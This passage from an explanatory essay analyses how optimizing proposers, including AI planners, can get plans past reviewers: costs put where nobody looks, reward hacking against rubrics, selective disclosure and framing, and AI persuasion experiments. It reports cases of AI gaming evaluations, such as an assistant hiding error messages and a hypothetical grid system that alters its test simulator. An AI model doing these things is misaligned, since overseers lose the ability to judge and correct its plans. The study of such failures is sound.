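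With normal errors, whether the commenter or Armstrong is right depends on the sign of k. If k is positive, plans with higher estimates are better on average, and the commenter is right to advise taking the top scorer. If k is zero, the top scorer is on average no better or worse than the rest. Armstrong's conclusion requires a negative k, and he uses bananas and apples to argue that seeming good and being good compete strongly enough to make k negative. That may be true of some choices, but it is not true of optimization in general.

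Heavy-tailed errors can support Armstrong even without such competition. Suppose again that 10,000 of the million plans are good, but that the veto holders judge every plan correctly except for one in every thousand, which they hugely overrate. These errors are equally common among good and bad plans, so they affect 10 good plans and 990 bad ones. As before, 10,990 plans pass and 91% of them are good. But the highest-rated plan will be one of the 1,000 overrated ones, and if the errors vary enough in size, the plans' real merits will hardly affect which of them ranks highest. Even though the proposer means no harm, the top plan will be good only about 1% of the time, compared with 91% for a passing plan chosen at random.

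The commenter's objection refutes the claim that high scores are bad in general, but it doesn't justify picking the top scorer when nobody knows how the errors behave. Armstrong later moved some way toward the critics. When asked in the same thread whether careful modeling of uncertainty and preferences could deal with most of the problem, he largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimizing might still be useful.

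### Extreme plans and their neighbors

The plan that maximizes some quantity often looks strange, because it pushes whatever the quantity leaves out to an extreme. Writers on AI safety call this edge instantiation. When Bill Hibbard proposed giving AI systems the goal of making people smile, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Making each face as small as possible maximizes their number, and the goal included no minimum size. An object picked at random from everything that counts as a smile would probably look fairly ordinary, unlike the molecular faces that maximize the count.

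In an approval check, the winning plan is therefore likely to be unusual, the kind reviewers are most likely to misjudge badly. For example, the water company will set everything that no party checks at whatever level sells the most water.

Suppose the fishing community notices the trouble and refuses. The company will then look for the best plan that still passes, which may be nearly the same plan with a small change that avoids the objection. This is the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem. In a standard illustration, programmers build an AI to make people happy and find that it intends to give them heroin. They forbid heroin, and it turns to cocaine. When they forbid all known drugs, it starts to research a new one, because the rules remove options without changing its goal.

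The problem arises when the proposer chooses plans for their results, there are too many possible plans for anyone to list the bad ones, and nobody has managed to state everything that matters. It does not arise in tic-tac-toe, where a player can check every move. One reply is that no sensible designer would build a system that maximizes something subject to a growing list of exceptions. Vetoes are better than such a list in one respect, because a veto holder can judge each new plan as a whole and refuse it for a reason nobody had thought of. But if the veto holders discover what is wrong with one of the 990 bad plans that pass, up to 989 others may remain, and each refusal gives the company information about which plans are likely to pass.

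### What a pass mark changes

An approval check tests only whether a plan is good enough. Whether this avoids the dangers of maximizing a score depends on how the proposer chooses among the plans that would pass. In the version of the example with occasional huge errors, the acceptance set is the same in every row below.

| How the proposer chooses among passing plans | Chance that the plan is good |
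|---|---|
| At random | 91% |
| By the highest estimate | about 1% |
| By its own goal, which favors bad plans | 0% |

A proposer that wants only to pass can easily end up in the second row. If it is unsure how the veto holders will judge a plan, it can raise its chance of approval by aiming well above the pass mark. Suppose an AI's goal is to put at least four buckets of water in a cauldron, with no credit for more. It might still keep adding water to raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. A pass mark limits the reward for a high estimate, but the proposer can still optimize its chance of passing.

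The selection can also happen in a minor part of the system. A planner might accept any plan that is likely enough to pass, but use a drafting program that always suggests the cheapest plan first. If leaving out protection for the fishery makes plans cheaper, the first acceptable plan is more likely to lack that protection than an acceptable plan drawn at random.

Even a truly random choice helps only if the pool contains enough good plans. If only 10 of the million plans were good, the same check would approve those 10 and about 1,000 bad ones, so a random passing plan would be good about 1% of the time. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that nearly safe AI systems may be much more common than safe ones, and that the worlds they produce may look just as good. If so, settling for an acceptable world offers little protection. A quantilizer, a design that chooses at random among the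 better options from a trusted source, also needs that source to contain enough good options.

Veto holders who see only the finished plan usually cannot tell how the proposer found it. They can rely on the 91% figure only if they know something about which plans the proposer searched and how it chose among them.

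## Costs placed where no veto holder looks

In the last section's examples, the veto holders read every plan in full and still misjudged some. Most reviewers see only part of a plan, so a proposer can raise their estimates of it by moving resources from the parts they don't examine to the parts they do.

Suppose a plan divides 12 units of money among a city's waterworks (a), farmers' canals (b) and some wetlands (c). The city is party A and values a plan at √a + √c. The farmers are party B and value it at √b + √c. The status quo is (4, 4, 4), which is worth 4 to each party, and either party can veto a change. Both care about the wetlands, but A can inspect only a and B can inspect only b. Each assumes that c will stay at 4.

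| Plan (a, b, c) | Each party's estimate | True value to each party |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 8) | 3.41 | 4.24 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 4.24 | 3.65 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.45 | 2.45 |

If the proposer offers (6, 6, 0), both parties see their own item grow and accept. Each party's payoff then falls from 4 to about 2.45. The review error is 2, the value of the wetlands each party assumed were still there. The parties would also refuse (2, 2, 8), the best plan that treats them equally, because it looks like a loss.

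A proposer with its own goal could do more damage by offering (4, 4, 0) and keeping the other 4 units. Each party sees no change and has no reason to refuse, but ends up with 2. If A and B compared their shares, they could detect the first plan, since 6 and 6 leave nothing for the wetlands. They would still miss the second, because they would expect the remaining 4 units to go to the wetlands.

### Why the unreviewed part empties

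*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how general this problem is. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and increasing any of them uses up more of a limited supply of resources. The person gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps improving the world according to that proxy.

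Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy covers. This would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the person ends up worse off than any chosen level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Steadily diminishing returns to each attribute are enough to meet this condition, given some technical assumptions. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. In the wetlands example, c cannot go below zero, so the theorem's unlimited harm cannot occur.

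The harm may also take a while to appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a system that recommends online content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. If the proxy covers only the first two, total value rises at first and then falls. Whichever two attributes the proxy covers, total value eventually drops below its starting point. The wetlands example can also show gains followed by losses. If the status quo were (1, 1, 10), worth 4.16 to each party, moving money from the wetlands to the waterworks and canals would help both parties until the plan reached (2, 2, 8), and hurt them after that. A few good proposals are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be good.

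One remedy in the model is to forbid any change to the attributes outside the proxy, but there may be many of these, and some may be unknown. Another is to keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most at the margin. At (5.5, 5.5, 1), for instance, a little more for the wetlands is worth more than twice as much to party A as the same amount for the waterworks, so A should by then be inspecting c. This works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it. It isn't possible when the parties vote only once, on a finished plan.

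The idea is older than AI safety. Economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort toward the ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this to AI systems that still care somewhat about the real goal. In their model, if evaluation drives a share λ of a system's behavior, a quality that nobody measures counts for only 1 − λ of its true weight, so it gets too little effort but not necessarily none.

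### Harm to people without a veto

In a variant of the example, only a village downstream cares about the wetlands, which protect it from floods. An outcome (a, b, c) is worth √a to party A, √b to party B and √c to the village, which has no veto. Moving from (4, 4, 4) to (6, 6, 0) raises the value to A and B from 2 to 2.45 each and lowers the value to the village from 2 to 0.

A and B have made no review error this time. They would still accept however closely they inspected c, because the plan really is better for them. Buchanan and Tullock point out that unanimity removes the risk of harm from other people's decisions, but it does so only for those whose consent counts.

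The two failures therefore need different remedies. When a plan hides a loss from veto holders, letting them inspect more helps. When the loss falls on outsiders, somebody must give them a veto, compensate them, or put what they depend on beyond the proposer's reach. A veto alone would not protect the village if the villagers couldn't find out what the plan would do to the wetlands. Some outsiders, such as people who will live in the valley in fifty years, can't hold a veto.

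Fixing the first failure may make the second worse. If A and B inspect everything and refuse any loss, a proposer that wants 4 units for itself can no longer take them from anything A or B values, but it can still take them from the village.

### Gaps between reviewers

Some costs go unnoticed because checking for them is nobody's job. In the river basin, no party's experts were responsible for the aquifer. Interactions between parts of a plan are easy to miss for the same reason. The city's engineers may approve the new wells and the farmers' engineers may approve the new canals, while nobody checks their combined effect.

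Wang and Huang argue that such gaps grow quickly as AI systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact. If every pair matters, a system with 10 tools has at least 55 qualities to check, and one with 100 tools has at least 5,050. Evaluators who can make five checks per tool would cover about 91% of the qualities in the first system and 10% in the second. These percentages count every interaction equally, so evaluators who knew which ones mattered could cover much more than 10% of what matters.

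When a language model is trained against a written checklist, with a second model scoring its answers, qualities the checklist omits can get worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical questions raised a small model's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written and the training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long. In one, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

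Missing items caused only part of the loss. The checklist added up points, so a model could make up for a missed emergency with easy extras such as a reminder to drink water. Grouping the same items, so that a group earned credit only if all its items were met, recovered a third of the loss. A veto works a little like this grouping, since A's gains cannot make up for B's losses. But each party still adds up gains and losses in its own estimate, so it may accept a plan with one serious fault if the plan has enough small attractions.

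Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a better checker reduced the number of items the model got credit for without earning it. Even with that checker, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges who didn't use it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Qualities that a checklist covers can also decline. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that scores on some parts of a checklist systematically fell as the total rose.

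### Costs that appear only outside the test

Reviewers may also measure the right thing under the wrong conditions. The best-known human case is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had to meet US limits on nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during a test. In normal driving, the 2.0-liter models emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, and the 3.0-liter models up to nine times.

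The EPA sent its first notice of violation in September 2015, and a week later announced that it would start screening for such software. In June 2016, it announced a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion over the 2.0-liter cars. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

A more precise laboratory instrument would not have caught this. The case combines both failures, because the software misled the regulator by hiding the pollution, and most of the harm fell on people who breathed the exhaust but had no say over whether the cars went on sale. They depended on the regulator to refuse on their behalf.

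Volkswagen's software was a deliberate fraud, but an optimizer might make test results diverge from ordinary performance without anyone intending it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The system is scored on how few outages occur and whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes improve its score but make a serious blackout more likely.

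### Judging from a partial record

People often judge an AI system from a record such as a log or a final report, without seeing everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system toward behavior that people prefer. In the paper's model, a person sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares outcomes according to that belief, so training favors whatever looks best to that person.

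Call the average amount by which people overrate a system's results E⁺, and the average amount by which they underrate them E⁻. Then

apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻.

Lang and colleagues compare the behavior that looks best with the behavior that is best. The best-looking behavior shows "deceptive inflation" if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher apparent value. It shows "overjustification" if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower true value, meaning the system gives up some true value to make a better impression.

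They prove that whenever the two behaviors differ, the best-looking one must show at least one of these faults, as long as the same events always produce the same record. The best-looking behavior has a higher apparent value but a lower true value, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means that E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. If the user isn't suspicious enough of a clean log, training rewards the hiding. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next, but instead uses the whole hour to show how much got done.

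Overjustification can be worthwhile under an approval check. Suppose a plan is worth 3 units more to the fishing community than the status quo, but the community wrongly believes it is worth 1 unit less. The proposer might add monitoring stations that prove the plan works but reduce its value to the community by 2 units. The community then accepts the plan and gains 1 unit, which is less than 3 but more than the 0 it would gain by refusing.

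A training method that accounts for what people could see solves part of the problem. Lang and colleagues tried one in four small tests with simulated people, and it found the best behavior in three, once by luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no amount of feedback could show that the user objected to the hiding. Lang and colleagues also note that apparent value equals true value if people know exactly how the system behaves and reason perfectly about it, even if they see nothing of the particular case.

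Later work tested a related problem on real people. A reviewer who must judge before the consequences arrive has to predict them, even if nobody hides anything. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot with simulated customers. One version learned from ratings that customers gave right after the conversation, and the other from ratings they gave after seeing how a purchase turned out. Then 200 people shopped with one version or the other.

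| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value (0 for no purchase, −1 for an unsuitable one, up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers could not tell the two versions apart at the time, and the first version left them worse off on average than buying nothing. Some of this happened because the first version sometimes claimed that products had features they lacked, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of delay. But a vote on a 30-year water plan, like the first rating in the table, comes before anybody knows the outcome.

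### Whether valued things come together

Critics of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model object to its assumption that the machine can trade any attribute for any other. An agent chooses actions, and most actions affect many things people value at once. It may be hard to improve the waterworks without also looking after the river, and harder still to improve both the waterworks and the canals while neglecting it. Each extra attribute that somebody inspects then makes the uninspected ones harder to sacrifice.

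This can greatly reduce the losses. In the first example, where A and B both value the wetlands, suppose that the wetlands filter the water, so that neither the waterworks nor the canals can use more than one and a half times what the wetlands receive. The best-looking equal split is then (4.5, 4.5, 3), which is worth 3.85 to each party, so each loses about 0.15 instead of 1.55. If the waterworks and canals could each use no more than the wetlands receive, the best-looking equal split would be (4, 4, 4) and neither party would lose anything.

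The protection lasts only until the proposer finds a way around the link. If the planning system can include a cheap treatment plant that does the same filtering, it can again offer something close to (6, 6, 0). An incomplete inspection may therefore be enough for a proposer of limited ability but not for a more capable one. Reviewers may also get better at working out what they care about, and it isn't obvious whether they or the proposer will improve faster.

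The checklist experiments suggest that whether overall quality improves along with the checklist score depends on the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges who saw no checklist preferred the trained model's creative writing in at least 98% of comparisons, so its overall quality seems to have improved. In medicine, two judge models preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

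A link between a proxy and a goal that holds among past plans may also disappear once somebody optimizes the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied simulated traffic control, pandemic response and blood-sugar management, and the training of language models. In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars influence the cars around them, and average speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds ordinarily go with shorter commutes. In all four cases, the proxy was correlated with the true goal under ordinary behavior, but optimizing the proxy broke the correlation and led to worse results on the true goal than before. Penalizing departures from ordinary behavior prevented this, and the stronger the original correlation, the smaller the penalty needed. Volkswagen broke a similar link, since a car that runs cleanly in the laboratory would ordinarily run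 fairly cleanly on the road.

Optimizing a measure that no longer tracks its goal need not lead to disaster. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Heavy-tailed errors in the measure make the strong form more likely.

Marklund and colleagues prove that giving a highly capable system a fixed goal leads to catastrophe unless the goal contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. But the proof assumes that the system can't infer the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, from the value of any other, which mostly excludes the regularities the critics rely on. They also prove that an incomplete goal can do better than no goal at all if the system optimizes it only moderately,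 although the theorem doesn't specify how much optimization is moderate.

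## Framing and selective disclosure to one veto holder

A proposer can change what a veto holder learns about a plan without changing the plan. It can choose which studies to commission, which results to mention and how to word them, all without making a false statement. The amount of harm depends largely on whether the veto holder understands how the proposer made those choices.

### Choosing which test to run

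Suppose a dam is either good or bad for the fishing community, and everyone agrees it has a 30% chance of being good. The community gains 1 unit by accepting a good dam, loses 1 by accepting a bad one, and gets 0 by refusing. It will accept if the chance of a good dam is at least 50%, so without more evidence it refuses.

The proposer wants approval whether the dam is good or bad. It can commission a study, but it must publish the result. A perfectly accurate study would win approval 30% of the time. A lenient study that passes every good dam and 3/7 of the bad ones would win approval more often. Since 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, the dam would pass 60% of the time, and a dam that passes would have an even chance of being good, which is just enough for the community to accept it.

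*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave its name to the theory of choosing which evidence to produce so that a rational audience acts as the sender wants. In the paper's example, a prosecutor decides how to investigate a defendant. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants.

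This is possible because the rules of probability require only that the veto holder's beliefs after seeing the evidence average out to its belief beforehand. In the dam example, the community ends up at 50% six times in ten and at 0% four times in ten, which averages 30%. No study could win approval more often, because at least half of the approved dams must be good and only 30% of dams are good, so at most 60% can be approved. More generally, if a project has a chance p of being good and the veto holder requires a higher chance t, the proposer can win approval with probability p/t.

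On average, the lenient study leaves the community no worse off than refusing every time. The community gains 1 unit in 30% of cases and loses 1 in another 30%, so half of the dams it approves are bad and its average gain is 0. A perfect study would have given it 0.3 units on average. No test can make a rational veto holder worse off on average than refusing every time if it knows how the proposer designed the test, because it can always ignore the result and refuse.

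The community would do better if it could commit to a stricter standard. If it refused any dam with less than a 75% chance of being good, the proposer's best study would pass only 1/7 of the bad dams. The community would then approve 40% of the time and gain 0.2 units on average. But it would have to refuse a dam with a 60% chance of being good, even though accepting looked better than refusing.

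All of this assumes the community knows how lenient the study is. If the community believed the study was perfect, the proposer could use one that passes every dam. The community would approve them all and lose 0.4 units on average.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender can't hide or alter the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption. An institution issues the report, but there is some chance that the sender controls what it says, and the reader can't tell whether this has happened. In the dam example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the proposer writes the report itself. The community will still accept a dam that passes, provided the honest study passes only 2/7 of bad dams instead of 3/7. If the chance of control rises above 3/7, or about 43%, even an honest study that passes no bad dams can't make up for it. A rational community then refuses every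 dam, including the good ones, so too much control over the evidence hurts the proposer.

### A veto holder who is unsure what it wants

The proposal was fixed in the dam example, but Kim and colleagues let the proposer choose both the policy and the evidence. As before, policies lie on a line with the status quo at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1, but the veto holder no longer knows its own ideal, θ. For instance, the fishing community may not know how much extra water the city could take before the fishery suffers. The proposer can commission a study to find out, and can choose how much it will reveal.

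Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 1, and each side's loss is the squared distance between the policy and its ideal. The veto holder's average loss is p² − 2pE[θ] + E[θ²] from a policy p and E[θ²] from the status quo, where E is the average over the veto holder's beliefs about θ. It therefore accepts a positive p when p is at most 2E[θ].

With no evidence, E[θ] is 0.25 and a proposal of 0.5 passes. The proposer does better with a study that reveals only whether θ is above −1/3. The veto holder refuses if it is not, which has probability 1/9. In the other 8/9 of cases, the average ideal is 1/3, and the veto holder accepts a proposal of 2/3. The table compares this with fuller information under the same assumptions.

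| What the study reveals about θ | Offer | Chance it passes | Proposer's average loss | Veto holder's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only whether θ is above −1/3 | 0.67 | 89% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Everything, to both sides | 2θ, up to a limit of 1 | 67% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Everything, to the veto holder alone | 0.67 | 44% | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The partial study helps the proposer because a refusal leaves the status quo in place, and the proposer's loss is the same whether θ is −0.4 or −0.5. But while those values remain possible, they lower the veto holder's expectation of θ and limit what it will accept. The proposer therefore lets the study reveal the worst news, which is rare, and gets a higher offer accepted the rest of the time. If the study also revealed whether θ is above 0, the proposer could pass its ideal policy two-thirds of the time, but the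 risk of being left with the status quo would raise its average loss to 0.33.

The veto holder's loss in the first two rows is 0.25, the same as if it always refused. The veto protects it from a greater loss, but it would have lost only 0.05 if it had known its own interests and kept that knowledge private. The proposer makes the same offer in the second and fourth rows, and the well-informed veto holder refuses it more than half the time.

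Persuasion matters most when the two sides are likely to disagree. If θ could be anywhere from −1 to 1, its average would be 0 and nothing would pass without evidence. With the same partial study, a proposal of 2/3 would pass two times in three. But if θ could not be below −1/3, the proposer would do best to reveal nothing.

These results depend on the proposer committing to a study before it knows θ. A proposer that already knew θ was at least 0.5 would want to prove it, because the veto holder would then accept 1 instead of 2/3. If those proposers all disclose θ, a veto holder who learns only that θ is above −1/3 will think it averages about 0.08 and accept no more than 0.17. A proposer that knows θ is 0.4 then has a reason to prove that too, and the vague announcement no longer gets the veto holder to accept 2/3. Kim and colleagues note that a proposer can avoid this problem by fixing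 its offer before it learns θ, because it then can't use good news to ask for more.

### Reading silence as bad news

The collapse of the vague announcement is an example of unraveling, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described in 1981. Their argument implies that a proposer who can prove what it knows, and can't lie, will end up disclosing nearly everything.

Suppose a plan is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to the fishing community, each equally likely. The proposer knows the value, can prove it at no cost, and wants the community's estimate to be as high as possible. If nobody disclosed, the community would estimate 3, so a proposer with a plan worth 4 or 5 would disclose. Silence would then mean a value of 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so a proposer with a 3 would disclose as well. That would lower the average for silence to 1.5, so a proposer with a 2 would also disclose.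 Only a proposer with a 1 would have no reason to disclose, and the community would infer from silence that the plan is worth 1. If the status quo is worth 2.5, the community would correctly accept plans worth 3, 4 or 5 and reject those worth 1 or 2.

Selective disclosure would be harmless if the veto holder always counted a missing fact against the plan as heavily as the worst fact that could fill the gap, but this safeguard fails in several ordinary situations.

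The proposer may not have the information. Ronald Dye, who studied why managers withhold news from investors, made this point in 1985. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the proposer has no figures at all, and that it conceals the figures when they show a value of 1 or 2. The average value of a plan with no figures is then

(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.7 ≈ 2.57.

Since this average is above 2.5, the community accepts, and a proposer who knows that its plan is worth 1 can get it approved by not disclosing that. If the chance of having no figures were only 20%, the average would be 2.08 and the community would refuse. It would also turn down proposers who really had no figures, whose plans are worth 3 on average. A proposer therefore benefits from seeming ignorant, and sometimes from staying ignorant. A planning system that can run any forecast in seconds may find it harder to claim ignorance,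 but the veto holders may not know which forecasts it ran.

An honest proposer will stay silent about a modest benefit if documenting it takes more money or effort than the resulting rise in the community's estimate is worth. A proposer with a bad plan can then stay silent too without revealing that the plan is bad.

A proposer can also bury a fact in a long document. Suppose it publishes everything, and the figures for dry years are on one page of a thousand. A reader with time for 50 pages, chosen at random, has a 5% chance of finding them. Nothing is missing, so the reader can't infer anything from an omission. That inference also requires readers to know which facts to expect. A community that has never heard of the aquifer won't notice that the summary leaves it out.

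Choosing among many true facts has a similar effect. Suppose 20 research groups forecast how the plan will affect the fishery. Their forecasts are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the proposer shows the community only the three most favorable forecasts, those three will overstate the effect by about 1.5 on average. A community that knows there were 20 forecasts can subtract 1.5. One that thinks there were only three will make a review error of about 1.5 on average, even though every forecast is genuine.

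Readers may not draw the right conclusion from an omission, even in a simple setting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game between senders with private information and receivers who had to act on it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders left out, at least until they had repeated feedback.

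In the example with values from 1 to 5, suppose the community treats an undisclosed value as 2.6. Proposers with a 1 or a 2 will stay silent, so the true average is 1.5. The community accepts these plans and ends up, on average, 1 unit worse off than if it had refused.

A proposer that handles many approvals also has the advantage of more feedback. A planning system that works in hundreds of river basins can observe how readers react to each omission, while a fishing community may vote on a river plan once in a generation and wait years to learn what the summary omitted.

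### The same facts in different words

The tactics described so far change how much information the veto holder gets. Kamenica's (2019) review of the theory similarly defines persuasion as influencing behavior by providing information, and assumes an audience that understands where the information comes from. Framing changes how a proposer describes a choice without changing the information, so a perfectly rational reader would not respond to it.

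The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of framing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first program was chosen by 72% of this group. Another group read about the same programs, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program.

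Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. The wording moved the reference point from everybody dying to nobody dying.

A veto often involves a similar choice. Suppose a plan guarantees that 200 of the river's 600 fishing boats can keep working, while a refusal leaves a one-third chance that all 600 can and a two-thirds chance that none can. The proposer will write about the 200 boats that keep working. If the plan were the gamble and refusal the sure thing, the proposer would write about the 400 boats certain to stop under a refusal. Both summaries would be accurate. A veto holder who reads only the proposer's summary sees only one wording, as each of Tversky and Kahneman's participants did.

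The proposer can influence the reference point in other ways. A plan that cuts the community's water may look like an improvement if a summary compares it with the driest year on record instead of the status quo.

### What makes AI systems persuasive

Large experiments suggest that an AI persuader's success depends more on how much information it provides than on its choice of words, despite what framing experiments might lead one to expect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

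Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points compared with a control group, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques from psychology did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

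The researchers also trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This is a small version of a proposer's search, with predicted agreement as the proxy. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points of persuasion for models with public weights, and made one small model at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. It also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. For commercial models, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less.

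Accuracy fell in other conditions that made models more persuasive. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the estimated persuasive effect was 15.9 points. The models made about 22 claims per conversation in these conditions, and 30% were inaccurate. In the average condition, they made about 6 claims, and 16% were inaccurate.

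The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. Even a well-meaning proposer could pick up this habit if long, detailed arguments win approval.

In a later set of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited champion debaters, among others, gave them paid time to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions by 13.9 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary participants. The debaters then spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI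 and see what it would have said in their place. Their average rose to 9.7, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. In the first two studies, none of the 318 estimates for individual people exceeded the AI's average.

Speed and length explain much of this advantage. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well across the groups of humans and AI systems, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

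Participants were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

More information can improve a decision, and some of the AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A veto holder who raises its estimate of a plan after reading 37 true and relevant facts may be correcting an earlier mistake. But the systems had instructions to argue for one side, so even their true claims were selected, like the three best forecasts out of 20. A careful reader would ask how many facts point the other way. The experiments can't show whether people weighed each claim, responded to the one that mattered to them, or took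 a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Persuasion can turn a refusal into an acceptance. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

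Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading protects a veto holder less than it might protect voters in an election campaign, because a veto holder usually decides soon after hearing the case, when the effect is near its largest, and its consent remains binding after the effect has faded.

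These experiments probably overstate what a proposer could do to a well-prepared veto holder. The participants were paid volunteers in short text conversations. They were not deciding anything that would affect their livelihoods, had no advisers, and heard from nobody on the other side. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. A city's water department, with its own engineers and months to decide, should be harder to sway. The fishing community may be more like the participants.

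### Omissions in AI systems' reports on their own work

An AI system that drafts a plan may also write the report on how it did so, including which checks it ran and what went wrong. Omissions from this report can mislead reviewers just as omissions about the river can.

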